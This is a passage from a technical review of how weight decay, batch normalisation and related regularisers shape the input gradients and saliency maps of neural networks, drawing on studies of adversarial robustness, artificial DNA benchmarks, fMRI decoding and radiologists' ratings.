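Halving all the weights that feed a normalised unit leaves its output unchanged but cuts the L2 penalty on those weights to a quarter. The penalty can therefore always shrink without making the function simpler. Van Laarhoven (2017) showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay affects such a layer through its effective learning rate.

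If the weight vector doubles in length, the output stays the same, so the loss gradient with respect to the weights halves. Each update is then half as long, and it is turning a vector that is twice as long. The direction of the weights, which is all that matters to the output, therefore changes a quarter as fast. In general the effective learning rate is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

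With $\eta = 0.1$, a weight norm of 10 gives an effective learning rate of 0.001, and a norm of 5 gives 0.004. The norm tends to keep growing without weight decay, which slows learning. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay balances this growth at a norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, so the effective rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Quadrupling the decay strength $\lambda$ therefore doubles the effective rate.

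To test this, van Laarhoven trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and rescaled the weights to a norm of 1 after every update. The strength of the weight decay then had almost no effect on the test error, unless the decay was very strong.

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test with a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, where weight decay raised accuracy from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. They trained another network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled each layer's weights to match that layer's norm in the network with decay. Rescaling does not change the network's current predictions, only the effective size of later training steps. It closed almost the whole gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the final layer closed the rest.

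Weight decay still constrains layers without normalisation, which usually include the final layer. Some training set-ups also apply decay to the scales $\gamma$. Van Laarhoven argues that this really constrains only the scales in the last layer, because with ReLU units, later normalisation cancels a common scaling of the earlier ones.

These remaining constraints may do little to improve saliency maps, since shrinking all the final layer's weights by the same factor only rescales the logits. Dombrowski and colleagues found that weight decay made the maps more stable in networks without batch normalisation, so the result may not hold for standard residual networks, which use it.

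Weight decay could still have an indirect effect, since a higher effective learning rate makes training noisier and may lead to a different function. An L2 penalty lowered geometric complexity in Dherin and colleagues' ResNet18, which has batch normalisation, but smaller logits might explain this. In networks without batch normalisation trained by stochastic gradient descent, Zhang and colleagues found that decay cut the squared norm of the Jacobian from 564 to 142 in a 16-layer VGG network and from 2,765 to 1,074 in a residual network.

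### Accuracy under noise and attack

The main evidence that batch normalisation makes trained networks rougher comes from Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compared networks with and without it on ordinary test images, images with random noise, and images altered by an attack. The attack repeatedly changes the pixels by small amounts in the direction that raises the loss, with a set limit on the total change to each pixel. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent, first without and then with batch normalisation.

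| Data and network | Ordinary images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8-layer VGG | 92.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 13-layer VGG | 91.7 → 93.0 | 77.8 → 67 | 40.3 → 28.5 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | 90.4 → 91.5 | 60.7 → 65.4 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0 → 97.9 | 93.0 → 76.6 | 66.7 → 22.9 |

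(The ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the top five. The strength of the noise and the attack varies between datasets.)

Batch normalisation raised ordinary accuracy in four of the five comparisons and lowered accuracy under attack in all of them. Under random noise, batch normalisation lowered accuracy on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it raised the accuracy of the 16- and 19-layer networks and made little difference to two shallower ones. The ImageNet networks came from a public library that did not give their training settings, so batch normalisation may not have been the only difference between the networks compared.

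These accuracies are in one respect a better guide to smoothness than the Jacobian norm, because rescaling the logits does not affect them. Under a small attack that changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the loss rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's input gradient. Low accuracy under attack therefore suggests that the function is steep compared with the margin by which the right class wins. It doesn't show that the gradient map is grainier, because a few large, well-placed entries could have the same effect as many scattered ones.

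Galloway and colleagues also tried weight decay in place of batch normalisation. They enlarged the MNIST images to 56 × 56 pixels and trained networks with two hidden layers, applying batch normalisation to at most one of those layers.

| Training | Ordinary images (%) | Random noise (%) | Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation only | 98.2 | 79.3 | 8.6 |
| Neither | 98.2 | 93.8 | 53.2 |
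| Both | 96.2 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| Weight decay only | 97.6 | 95.9 | 87.9 |

Replacing batch normalisation with weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 8.6 to 87.9 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. Removing batch normalisation accounted for slightly more than half of the gain, and adding weight decay accounted for the rest. Weight decay also greatly helped the network with batch normalisation, which fits the theory because some of that network's layers were not normalised.

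Larger images made the networks without weight decay more vulnerable. As image width increased from 28 to 84 pixels, their accuracy under attack fell from 66.7 to 47.6 per cent without batch normalisation and from 22.9 to 6.1 per cent with it. With weight decay and no batch normalisation, accuracy under attack was 87.9 per cent at both 56 and 84 pixels.

### Is the cause steepness or outdated statistics?

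Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute this vulnerability instead to the means and variances collected during training, which no longer fit once an attack shifts the values inside the network. To test this, they replaced the fixed statistics in trained networks with those of the attacked batch. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 23.1 to 46.6 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.1 to 87.2 per cent. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 4.4 to 19.0 per cent.

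The two explanations overlap. If an attack shifts a unit's raw value by the same amount $\delta$ on every image, normalising with fixed statistics turns this into a shift of $\gamma\delta/\sigma$, while normalising with the batch's own statistics cancels it. Using the fixed statistics does harm because the network is sensitive to the shift. A saliency map of the finished network also uses the fixed statistics, so it would reflect that sensitivity. The experiment still shows that much of the damage comes from changes that many images in a batch share.

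The gain in ordinary accuracy may not depend on normalising every layer. Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested three effects of batch normalisation separately in *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*. Preventing explosive growth at the final layer, at the start of training and during it, recovered much of the improvement in test accuracy. This alone raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 50-layer residual network without batch normalisation by 2.9 per cent. In EfficientNet-B8, a larger, more accurate network, it matched the 0.9 per cent gain from dropout.

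If Dauphin and Cubuk are right, batch normalisation may improve predictions mostly through the final layer, while its effect on the input gradient comes from every normalised layer. It could then improve predictions while making the input gradient worse, much as accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions in most of Galloway and colleagues' comparisons.

### Growth of the gradient with depth

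In an untrained network, the effect of $\gamma/\sigma$ can build up from layer to layer. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) analyse very wide, fully connected networks with random weights. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, and that changing the size of the initial weights cannot prevent this growth. With ReLU units and large batches, the squared norm of the gradient grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi - 1)$, or about 1.47, per layer.

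This number follows from the formula for a single unit. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the normalised values follow a standard normal distribution. After the ReLU, they have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If a unit in the next layer adds up many of these values with random weights whose squares sum to 1, its raw value also has a variance of about 0.34 over the data. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.34, or 2.93. Half the ReLU units are inactive for any given input, which reduces this factor to 1.47 per layer. Over 20 layers, the gradient itself becomes about 46 times as large.

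Without batch normalisation, the usual initial weights are just large enough to make up for the inactive units, so the gradient keeps its size. Batch normalisation upsets this balance by subtracting the mean, which accounts for about a third of the ReLU's average squared output, and then scaling the remainder up to a variance of 1.

Yang and colleagues let the batch statistics vary with each input, as in training. With large batches, one image barely affects these statistics, so the growth should be similar when they are fixed. A more serious limitation is that the theory describes untrained networks. After one training step, the gradients in different layers were much more similar in size, so the formula cannot predict how steep a trained network will be.

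Depth can have the opposite effect in residual networks, at least on shattering, which is the loss of similarity between the gradients at different inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues first looked at untrained networks without skip connections. Without batch normalisation, units in deep layers tended to be active for every input or for none. A unit that is always active is linear, and one that is never active has no effect, so neither adds a kink among the data. With batch normalisation, most units were active for about half the inputs. The network makes fuller use of its non-linear units, but its gradient differs much more from one input to the next.

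In residual networks, their theory predicts that batch normalisation keeps the gradients at different inputs much more similar. Without it, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $(3/4)^L$ after $L$ layers. At 50 layers this is less than one in a million, compared with about 0.14 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation also makes the variance of the gradient grow in proportion to $L$ instead of doubling with every layer.

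In the residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, so the total's standard deviation $\sigma$ increases with depth. Batch normalisation in a later block divides by this larger $\sigma$, which reduces the block's effect on the gradient relative to the skip connection's. In the plain network, $\sigma$ is less than 1, so dividing by it makes the function steeper.

However, batch normalisation still made Galloway and colleagues' trained networks less robust to noise, even with skip connections. They compared a standard 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a version that had a special initialisation and only one normalisation layer. The standard network was more accurate on ordinary images (95.9 against 94.6 per cent) but less accurate under noise (58 against 69 per cent). Keeping gradients similar across inputs at the start of training evidently does not guarantee that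 the trained network will be robust.

### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Normalisation can also affect how useful a saliency map looks to experts. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained 50-layer residual networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of the lungs. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others adversarially, using images altered slightly to make the network make mistakes.

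They also tried a dual version of adversarial training, in which the original and altered images pass through the same convolutional weights but separate batch normalisation layers, each with its own means, variances, scales and shifts. The network therefore contains two functions, whose input gradients can differ.

Six radiologists rated maps of the loss gradient for 100 images from each dataset on a scale from 0 (no correlation with the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous indication of it).

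| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of normalisation layers | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

For X-rays and CT images, most of the improvement came with adversarial training, and separate normalisation layers added a little more. For MRI scans, nearly all of the improvement came with the separate layers. Even the best average score, 2.69, is between a "doubtful" moderate correlation and a "definite" partial one.

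The dual networks also avoided most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes, and on the chest X-rays Han and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic performance from ordinary training. The maps therefore improved a great deal with little change in accuracy. However, every network in the study had batch normalisation, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether removing it would have helped. The radiologists also judged whether the maps pointed to the disease, not whether the network relied on those pixels.

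Han and colleagues tested smoothness more directly by switching between the two sets of normalisation layers in one trained network. They plotted the loss as they moved the input in an adversarial direction and in a random one. With the convolutional weights unchanged, the loss surface was much smoother with the layers trained on altered images than with those trained on the originals. The normalisation layers alone can therefore make a network much smoother or rougher in its input, depending on the images they were trained on.

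### Layer normalisation and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, mostly use layer normalisation or close variants of it. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single input, whereas batch normalisation computes them over a batch for a single unit. There seems to be no controlled test of how layer normalisation and its variants affect the clarity of input gradients, and results for batch normalisation may not carry over.

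One difference is that layer normalisation keeps responding to the input after training, so it cannot be merged into the weights. If a layer has $n$ units with raw values $h$, standard deviation $s$ and normalised values $\hat h$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{n}\hat h \hat h^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two negative terms, which vanish from batch normalisation after training, remain here. They remove any effect of shifting all the units together or stretching them about their mean. The factor $1/s$ now varies between inputs, so the gradient can be steep for an input that produces similar values across the layer and shallow for one that produces very different values.

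Weight decay has the same limitation as before, because multiplying the layer's weight matrix by a constant does not change the normalised values. If the first layer has no biases, multiplying the input by a constant does not change them either. Halving every feature then leaves the output unchanged but doubles the input gradient. For such a network, the gradient-times-input scores always add up to zero, however confident the prediction is.

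## Do regularisers improve gradient maps more than test performance?

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the most stable maps on CIFAR-10 needed stronger weight decay than the best accuracy did. But a stable map can still be wrong, so to compare gains in map quality with gains in test performance, we need data for which we know the right map. Most experiments with such data use artificial DNA. They show that networks with almost equal test performance can have maps of very different quality, but they provide much weaker evidence that regularisers generally improve maps more than performance.

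### Why researchers use artificial DNA

Cells control their genes partly through proteins that bind to short patterns in DNA. These patterns, called motifs, are usually less than 20 bases long, and biologists have catalogued many of them. An experimenter can generate random sequences, plant some of these motifs at recorded positions, and let the motifs alone determine the label. Because we know where the motifs are, we can check whether each part of a saliency map is right.

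This is rarely possible with photographs, because the background often carries information about the label. A random DNA background carries none, so a network that predicts well must use the planted motifs. It may not need all of them, though, so an accurate map may still score lower because it doesn't highlight a motif the network ignores.

### From a trade-off to no clear relation

The first results suggested that better predictions come with worse maps. *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019) found that deeper networks predicted new sequences better but had less interpretable attribution maps. Regularisation, random noise in the training data and adversarial training all improved the maps significantly. The gains were largest on small datasets, which makes sense because more functions fit a smaller dataset, so a regulariser has more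 influence over which one the network learns.

Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, then compared several regularisers on artificial DNA and found no clear trade-off between test performance and the quality of saliency maps. Networks that performed well could have good or bad maps. Conventional regularisers, when tuned well, gave both high performance and good maps. Their results were similar to those of manifold mixup, a more elaborate method that trains the network on blends of two examples and their labels, mixing hidden-layer values as well as inputs.

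Comparing a carefully tuned new method with an old one at its default setting would favour the new one. It is also much harder to tell which setting gives the best maps on real DNA, where nobody knows the right map.

### An experiment with 390 networks

*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment. Koo is also an author of this study, so the three studies are not fully independent. The team generated 20,000 sequences of 200 bases each. Positive sequences contained at least three motifs from a core set of five, and negative sequences contained motifs from a set with 50 others. The team trained the networks on 14,000 of the sequences and tested them on another 4,000.

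Each network had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with or without batch normalisation, and used either the ReLU or the exponential function in its first layer. Training was either standard or included one of six additions: noise in the inputs, noise in the hidden layers, mixup of the inputs, manifold mixup, adversarial training, or a penalty on the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of each weight matrix. There were 26 designs with 15 networks each, 390 in total. Dropout was on by default, and no design varied it or weight decay, so batch normalisation is the only one of our three regularisers that the experiment tests.

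Majdandzic and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive sequence a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They kept the 327 networks that reached 0.97. For each of these, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio from the saliency maps of the positive sequences:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\text{average score at the planted positions}}{\text{average of the ten highest scores elsewhere}}$$

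If the planted positions score 0.6 on average and the ten highest background scores average 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. A biologist who looked only at the tallest peaks would then often pick the wrong bases. The measure is demanding, since ten false peaks in a sequence of 200 bases are enough to spoil it. Doubling the logits leaves it unchanged. (The ratio that Woerl and colleagues used has the same name but measures agreement between networks.)

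Majdandzic and colleagues found no correlation between test performance and signal-to-noise ratio among the 327 networks. Across the 26 designs, the average AUROC ranged only from 0.973 to 0.983, while the average signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.47 to 2.98.

### Batch normalisation in the same experiment

The study's appendix has data for comparing networks with and without batch normalisation in 12 pairs of designs. Each table entry gives the value without batch normalisation, then with it.

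| Addition to training | SNR, ReLU | Networks kept, ReLU | SNR, exponential | Networks kept, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 → 1.48 | 12 → 4 | 1.72 → 2.45 | 15 → 9 |
| Input noise | 0.94 → 0.88 | 14 → 15 | 2.49 → 2.98 | 13 → 15 |
| Hidden-layer noise | 0.83 → 1.10 | 12 → 5 | 2.00 → 2.79 | 15 → 12 |
| Mixup | 0.75 → 1.57 | 15 → 3 | 1.93 → 2.46 | 15 → 12 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.60 → 0.56 | 14 → 12 | 1.51 → 2.06 | 15 → 14 |
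| Spectral-norm penalty | 1.57 → 1.36 | 15 → 8 | 1.78 → 2.04 | 13 → 11 |

(The numbers of networks kept, including 29 with adversarial training, add up to 317 and not 327, so a few of them may be slightly off.)

Batch normalisation raised the signal-to-noise ratio in nine of the 12 pairs, but for the ReLU networks the filter may explain the improvement. The ratio rose in only three of the six ReLU pairs. In those three, only 3 to 5 of the 15 normalised networks reached the required AUROC of 0.97, so a few unusually successful networks were compared with nearly all of the unnormalised ones. In the other three ReLU pairs, where at least eight normalised networks passed, batch normalisation lowered the ratio.

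The improvement looks more genuine with the exponential function. The ratio rose in all six pairs, including the pair with input noise, where all 15 normalised networks passed.

This is surprising, because batch normalisation usually made networks less robust to noise and attacks in Galloway and colleagues' experiments. The measures differ, since the signal-to-noise ratio ignores how steep the function is overall. The data may also matter. Batch normalisation amplifies directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and photographs have many of these because neighbouring pixels are similar. In random DNA, the bases at different positions are unrelated, so there are fewer such directions to amplify.

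The choice of activation function in the first layer mattered more than most of the regularisers. The exponential gave a higher ratio than the ReLU in all 13 possible comparisons. In the plain network without batch normalisation, it raised the ratio from 0.78 to 1.72 but the AUROC only from 0.974 to 0.976. The slope and curvature of an exponential grow without limit as its input increases, so clean maps evidently don't require a function with a small slope or low curvature at every layer. In their review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) suggest that such strongly non-linear functions amplify the motifs and suppress the background.

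Adversarial training lowered the ratio from 0.78 to 0.47 with the ReLU and from 1.72 to 1.15 with the exponential. This conflicts with Koo and colleagues' earlier result, so the benefit of adversarial training for DNA maps may depend on details of the method.

### How much the missing correlation proves

A filter on performance can hide a correlation between performance and map quality. Suppose the correlation among all networks is $\rho$, and the filter reduces the standard deviation of performance to a fraction $u$ of its original value. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the remaining networks is

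$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $u = 0.3$, the remaining correlation is only 0.22. However, the filter removed just 63 of the 390 networks. If performance followed a bell curve, removing the lowest 63 would give $u = 0.79$ and reduce a correlation of 0.6 to 0.51. The filter could therefore hide a strong correlation only if the rejected networks had performed far worse than the rest.

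Mixing the two kinds of first layer may be a bigger problem. Across all 26 design averages in the appendix, the correlation between the AUROC and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.24. It is 0.06 for the 13 exponential designs alone, but 0.71 for the 13 ReLU designs. These are averages of different numbers of networks, and 13 points are not many. Still, the correlations suggest that better performance went with better maps among the ReLU networks, and that the large gap between the two kinds of network obscured this.

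Choosing the network with the best test performance would reduce map quality among the exponential designs but not among the ReLU designs. The ReLU design with the highest AUROC (0.983) also had the highest signal-to-noise ratio (1.57). The exponential design with the highest AUROC (also 0.983) had a ratio of 1.78, while another with an AUROC of 0.981 had a ratio of 2.98, so choosing by performance would lower the ratio by 40 per cent for a gain of 0.002 in AUROC.

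This way of putting the question also avoids comparing two gains that have no common unit, and that can each look larger or smaller depending on how we express them. In the ReLU networks without batch normalisation, the spectral-norm penalty raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.983, an increase of about 1 per cent. Equivalently, it cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.6 to 1.7 per cent, a drop of 35 per cent. It also doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a rise of 100 per cent in the ratio or a fall of 50 per cent in its inverse.

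Performance also has little room to improve, because an AUROC of 0.974 can rise by at most 0.026, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio has no upper limit. On such an easy task, even a regulariser that made the predictions perfect would appear to improve the maps more than performance. On a harder task, performance could improve more, and the result might be different.

Performance on ordinary test data may also be the wrong measure to compare with the maps. A gradient map of a DNA sequence describes how the output should respond to small changes in the sequence. Nagai and colleagues point out that standard tests use natural sequences that closely resemble the training data, and that good results on them do not guarantee good predictions for altered sequences. Networks that predict the measured effects of mutations more accurately might well have better maps, even if map quality is unrelated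 to ordinary test performance.

### Perfect accuracy with unequal maps

The ceiling is easiest to see in a study of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity across the brain. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) generated images of 32 × 32 pixels, with small active squares in place of active brain regions. Each of three classes, A, B and C, had one active square of its own and shared one with each of the other two classes. Other squares were active in every class, so they carried no information about which class an image belonged to. McClure and colleagues then added random noise to every pixel.

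They defined the correct map for a class as its noise-free template minus the average of the three templates. For class A, a square active only in A has the value 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, and one active only in A and B has the value 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. A square active in all three classes has the value 0, and one active only in B has the value −⅓. The first score is the correlation between this map and the saliency map. The second score tests whether the gradient for another class shows the changes that would turn the image into one of that class.

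Every model classified the test images perfectly, but the quality of the maps varied widely. In the preprint of the study, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020) report that training with random noise did not significantly improve the first score and lowered the second. Adversarial training raised both. The experiment shows that map quality can improve while accuracy stays the same. It cannot show that the maps improve more than accuracy would on a harder task, because accuracy was already perfect.

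McClure and colleagues also trained networks to tell which of seven tasks a person was doing during a real scan, using data from 965 people. Adversarial training again improved a convolutional network's maps by both scores, but did not significantly change its accuracy, which was 98.1 per cent compared with 98.4 per cent for the ordinary version. In a linear version of the network, where accuracy had more room to rise, adversarial training improved the maps and also raised accuracy from 95.7 to 99.2 per cent, removing about four fifths of the errors.

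McClure and colleagues trained all the neural networks with an L2 penalty, so the study doesn't test the effect of weight decay. The reference maps for the real scans are only approximate, because the team derived them from the same noisy images that the networks classified.

A method's ranking on artificial data can reverse on real data. A simple classifier that compares each image with the average image of every class had the best maps by the first score when the active squares in the artificial images were always in the same places. It had the worst maps on the real scans, where the active regions vary from person to person.

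Something similar may apply to DNA. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested five attribution methods on three large DNA models trained to predict where particular proteins bind in the human genome. For one protein with a long, distinctive motif, the highest-scoring region of the map usually overlapped the known binding site. For two proteins that bind in regions with an unusual mix of bases, it almost never did, although the models predicted binding reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overall mix of bases confounds the explanations. Artificial DNA with a uniformly random background lacks this confounder, so the maps may look more reliable on it than they would on a real genome.

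### Do accurate maps need more data than accurate predictions?

Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, give a theoretical reason why a network might predict well before its gradients are accurate. They define the error of a saliency map as its distance from the map of the network $f^*$ that would predict best on new data:

$$\text{error}(x) = \|\nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_x f^*(x)\|$$

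They then derive an upper limit on how much larger this error can be, on average, for new inputs than for the training examples. The method extends a known limit for prediction. In both cases, the part of the limit that depends on the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, but for maps it contains an extra factor:

$$s_1 + s_1 s_2 + \dots + s_1 s_2 \cdots s_L$$

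Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, multiplied by an upper bound on the first and second derivatives of the activation function. The extra terms arise, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' upper bound on curvature, because the slopes of the activation functions can change in several layers at once.

In a three-layer network with $s_i = 2$ in each layer, the factor is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, so we would need about 14 times as many training examples to bring this part of the limit down to its level for prediction. If a regulariser reduces each $s_i$ to 1.8, the factor falls to 10.9, and the product $s_1 s_2 s_3$, which appears in both limits, falls from 8 to 5.8. The limit for prediction then falls to 0.73 times its old value, and the limit for maps falls to 0.57 times.

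This suggests that shrinking the weights helps the maps more than the predictions, although some of the fall is only rescaling, since smaller gradients have smaller errors. These are also upper limits, so a higher one does not prove that the actual error is larger. The result for plain gradients requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. $f^*$ is also not unique if several networks predict equally well but have different gradients, as they can when features are redundant.

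Choi and Farnia's experiments provide some support for the theory. They split the training images into 2 to 16 separate parts and trained a network on each part. On CIFAR-10, as the parts got smaller, the networks' maps for the same test images diverged faster than their predictions did. Both were measured by rank correlation, so this experiment comes closer than the others to using a common unit. The comparison is still uneven, because a prediction has only ten entries, most of them close to zero, while a map has thousands.

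Choi and Farnia also used one network to generate small changes to test images, and measured how much these changes altered another network's integrated gradients. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the original and altered maps was 0.37 after training on half the data and 0.28 after training on a sixteenth. If scarce data contributes to noisy maps, regularisers should help most when data is scarce, as Koo and colleagues found. Choi and Farnia left dropout and batch normalisation to future work.

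### A direct test of the L2 penalty

The clearest evidence on the L2 penalty itself comes from linear models, whose logit gradients are their weights. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 penalty strengths and 100 random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

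The strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits under a strong penalty and in none under a weak one. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits under a strong penalty and in 87 under a weak one.

So the L2 penalty changed the explanation far more than it changed performance. We can't say whether it improved the explanation, because nobody knows the right ranking, and there may not be a single right one. With a very strong penalty, each weight becomes proportional to the gene's own association with the label, regardless of the other genes. With a weak penalty, a weight reflects what the gene adds beyond the others. In the earlier example, where the target equals $x_1$ and the second feature has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, the ratio of the two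 weights goes from 1 : 0 with no penalty to nearly 1 : 0.9 with a very strong one. A biologist looking for a marker of cancer might prefer the weights from a strong penalty, and one looking for causes might prefer those from a weak penalty or none.

### What the studies found

The table shows the changes in performance and map quality side by side. None of the studies varied the rate of ordinary dropout and reported both.

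| Study | Regulariser or other change | Performance | Map quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Greater depth | Better | Worse |
| Labelson and colleagues | Tuned conventional regularisers, compared with manifold mixup | Similar | Similar |
| Majdandzic and colleagues | Batch normalisation, exponential first layer | AUROC 0.976 → 0.974 | SNR 1.72 → 2.45 |
| Majdandzic and colleagues | Spectral-norm penalty, ReLU | AUROC 0.974 → 0.983 | SNR 0.78 → 1.57 |
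| Majdandzic and colleagues | Adversarial training, ReLU | AUROC 0.974 → 0.973 | SNR 0.78 → 0.47 |
| McClure and colleagues, artificial images | Random noise in training | 100% → 100% | One score unchanged, the other lower |
| McClure and colleagues, artificial images | Adversarial training | 100% → 100% | Both scores higher |
| McClure and colleagues, brain scans | Adversarial training, convolutional network | 98.4% → 98.1% | Both scores higher |
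| Bensmail | Strong L2 penalty, compared with a weak one | 0.21 points apart | Different genes, no known right answer |

### Choosing a network for its maps

Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate accuracy and explanations separately, which few do. They surveyed 3,575 papers that apply interpretable machine learning to genomics, using a language model to extract the details, and found that 86 per cent used a single explanation method. Most reported only one to three successful examples. They recommend using at least three methods of different kinds, comparing each with random scores, and reporting results for the whole test set. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than chance, they advise going no further with the interpretation. The rule on disagreement may be too strict, since some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution, which can differ.

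When nobody knows the right map, researchers can add features whose effects they know. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, did this with networks that predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. They added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many the attribution methods ranked near the top. In a separate network, they added decoys with no link to height and checked how often the methods ranked these highly. All their networks had the same batch normalisation, dropout and L2 penalty, but this test could also compare different regularisers on real data.

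An easier check is whether the same patterns recur across maps. Majdandzic and colleagues take the highest-scoring tenth of the positions in each map, count the six-letter words found there, and measure how far their frequencies differ from those in the sequences as a whole. Real motifs recur in many sequences, while false peaks mostly fall on unrelated words. On the artificial DNA, this score broadly tracked the signal-to-noise ratio. Its main weakness is that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many.

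Researchers should also train several copies of the network they choose. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) reports on sets of 100 networks that differed in their initial weights, the order of the data, the units that dropout removed, or all three. On tabular data, changing the initial weights usually led to the least agreement between networks on the most important features. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less.

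If the copies disagree, averaging their maps can make the result depend on which copies were included. Bensmail simulated researchers who average the explanations from a range of penalty strengths and report the top 50 genes. The list typically shared 41 genes with one of the fitted models, and where the researcher had centred the range mostly determined which one. Bensmail therefore recommends reporting how the range was chosen and how much of the final list any single model supports.

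Nagai and colleagues advise treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing them on the network. If the map highlights a motif, researchers can delete the motif and see whether the prediction falls, then insert it into random sequences and see whether the prediction rises. It is best to run these tests on sequences that were not used to choose the network, because a network chosen for its good maps on one set of sequences will tend to look better on that set than on others.

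## Do methods that target smoothness directly work better?

Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation change the input gradient only as a side effect. Other training methods act on it directly by penalising its size, penalising how fast it changes, or training the network on adversarial inputs constructed from it. These methods can improve a saliency map in ways that ordinary regularisers can't, but they need more computation and often reduce accuracy.

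### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added the squared norm of the loss's input gradient to the loss $L$:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2^2$$

Drucker and Le Cun introduced this penalty in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. Minimising it requires differentiating a gradient, which slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

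In a linear model, penalising the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input is the same as an L2 penalty on the weights, because the gradient is the weight vector. In a deep network, weight decay limits the size of each weight matrix, while a gradient penalty limits the gradient that all the matrices produce together at the training examples.

When the penalty is on the gradient of the loss, and not of the logits, a network can sometimes reduce it by making its logits steeper. Suppose there are two classes, the difference between their logits is $wx$, and $\pi$ is the probability of the correct class. The penalty is proportional to $(1-\pi)^2 w^2$, which at $x = 1$ is 0.057 for $w = 2$ but only 0.005 for $w = 4$. This doesn't seem to have happened in practice, since the penalised networks gave more probability to the other classes than ordinary networks did.

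Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. All the networks had batch normalisation and dropout, so any benefit of the penalty was in addition to theirs. The penalised networks were much more accurate on images altered to fool other networks. Their gradient maps also looked smoother and easier to interpret, but Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps only by eye.

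Their human experiment tested the gradients indirectly. Eleven people each looked at 30 images of digits that an attack had altered until a network predicted a different digit. The attack uses the network's gradients to decide what to change. If those gradients follow the shapes of digits, the altered image should begin to look like the new digit.

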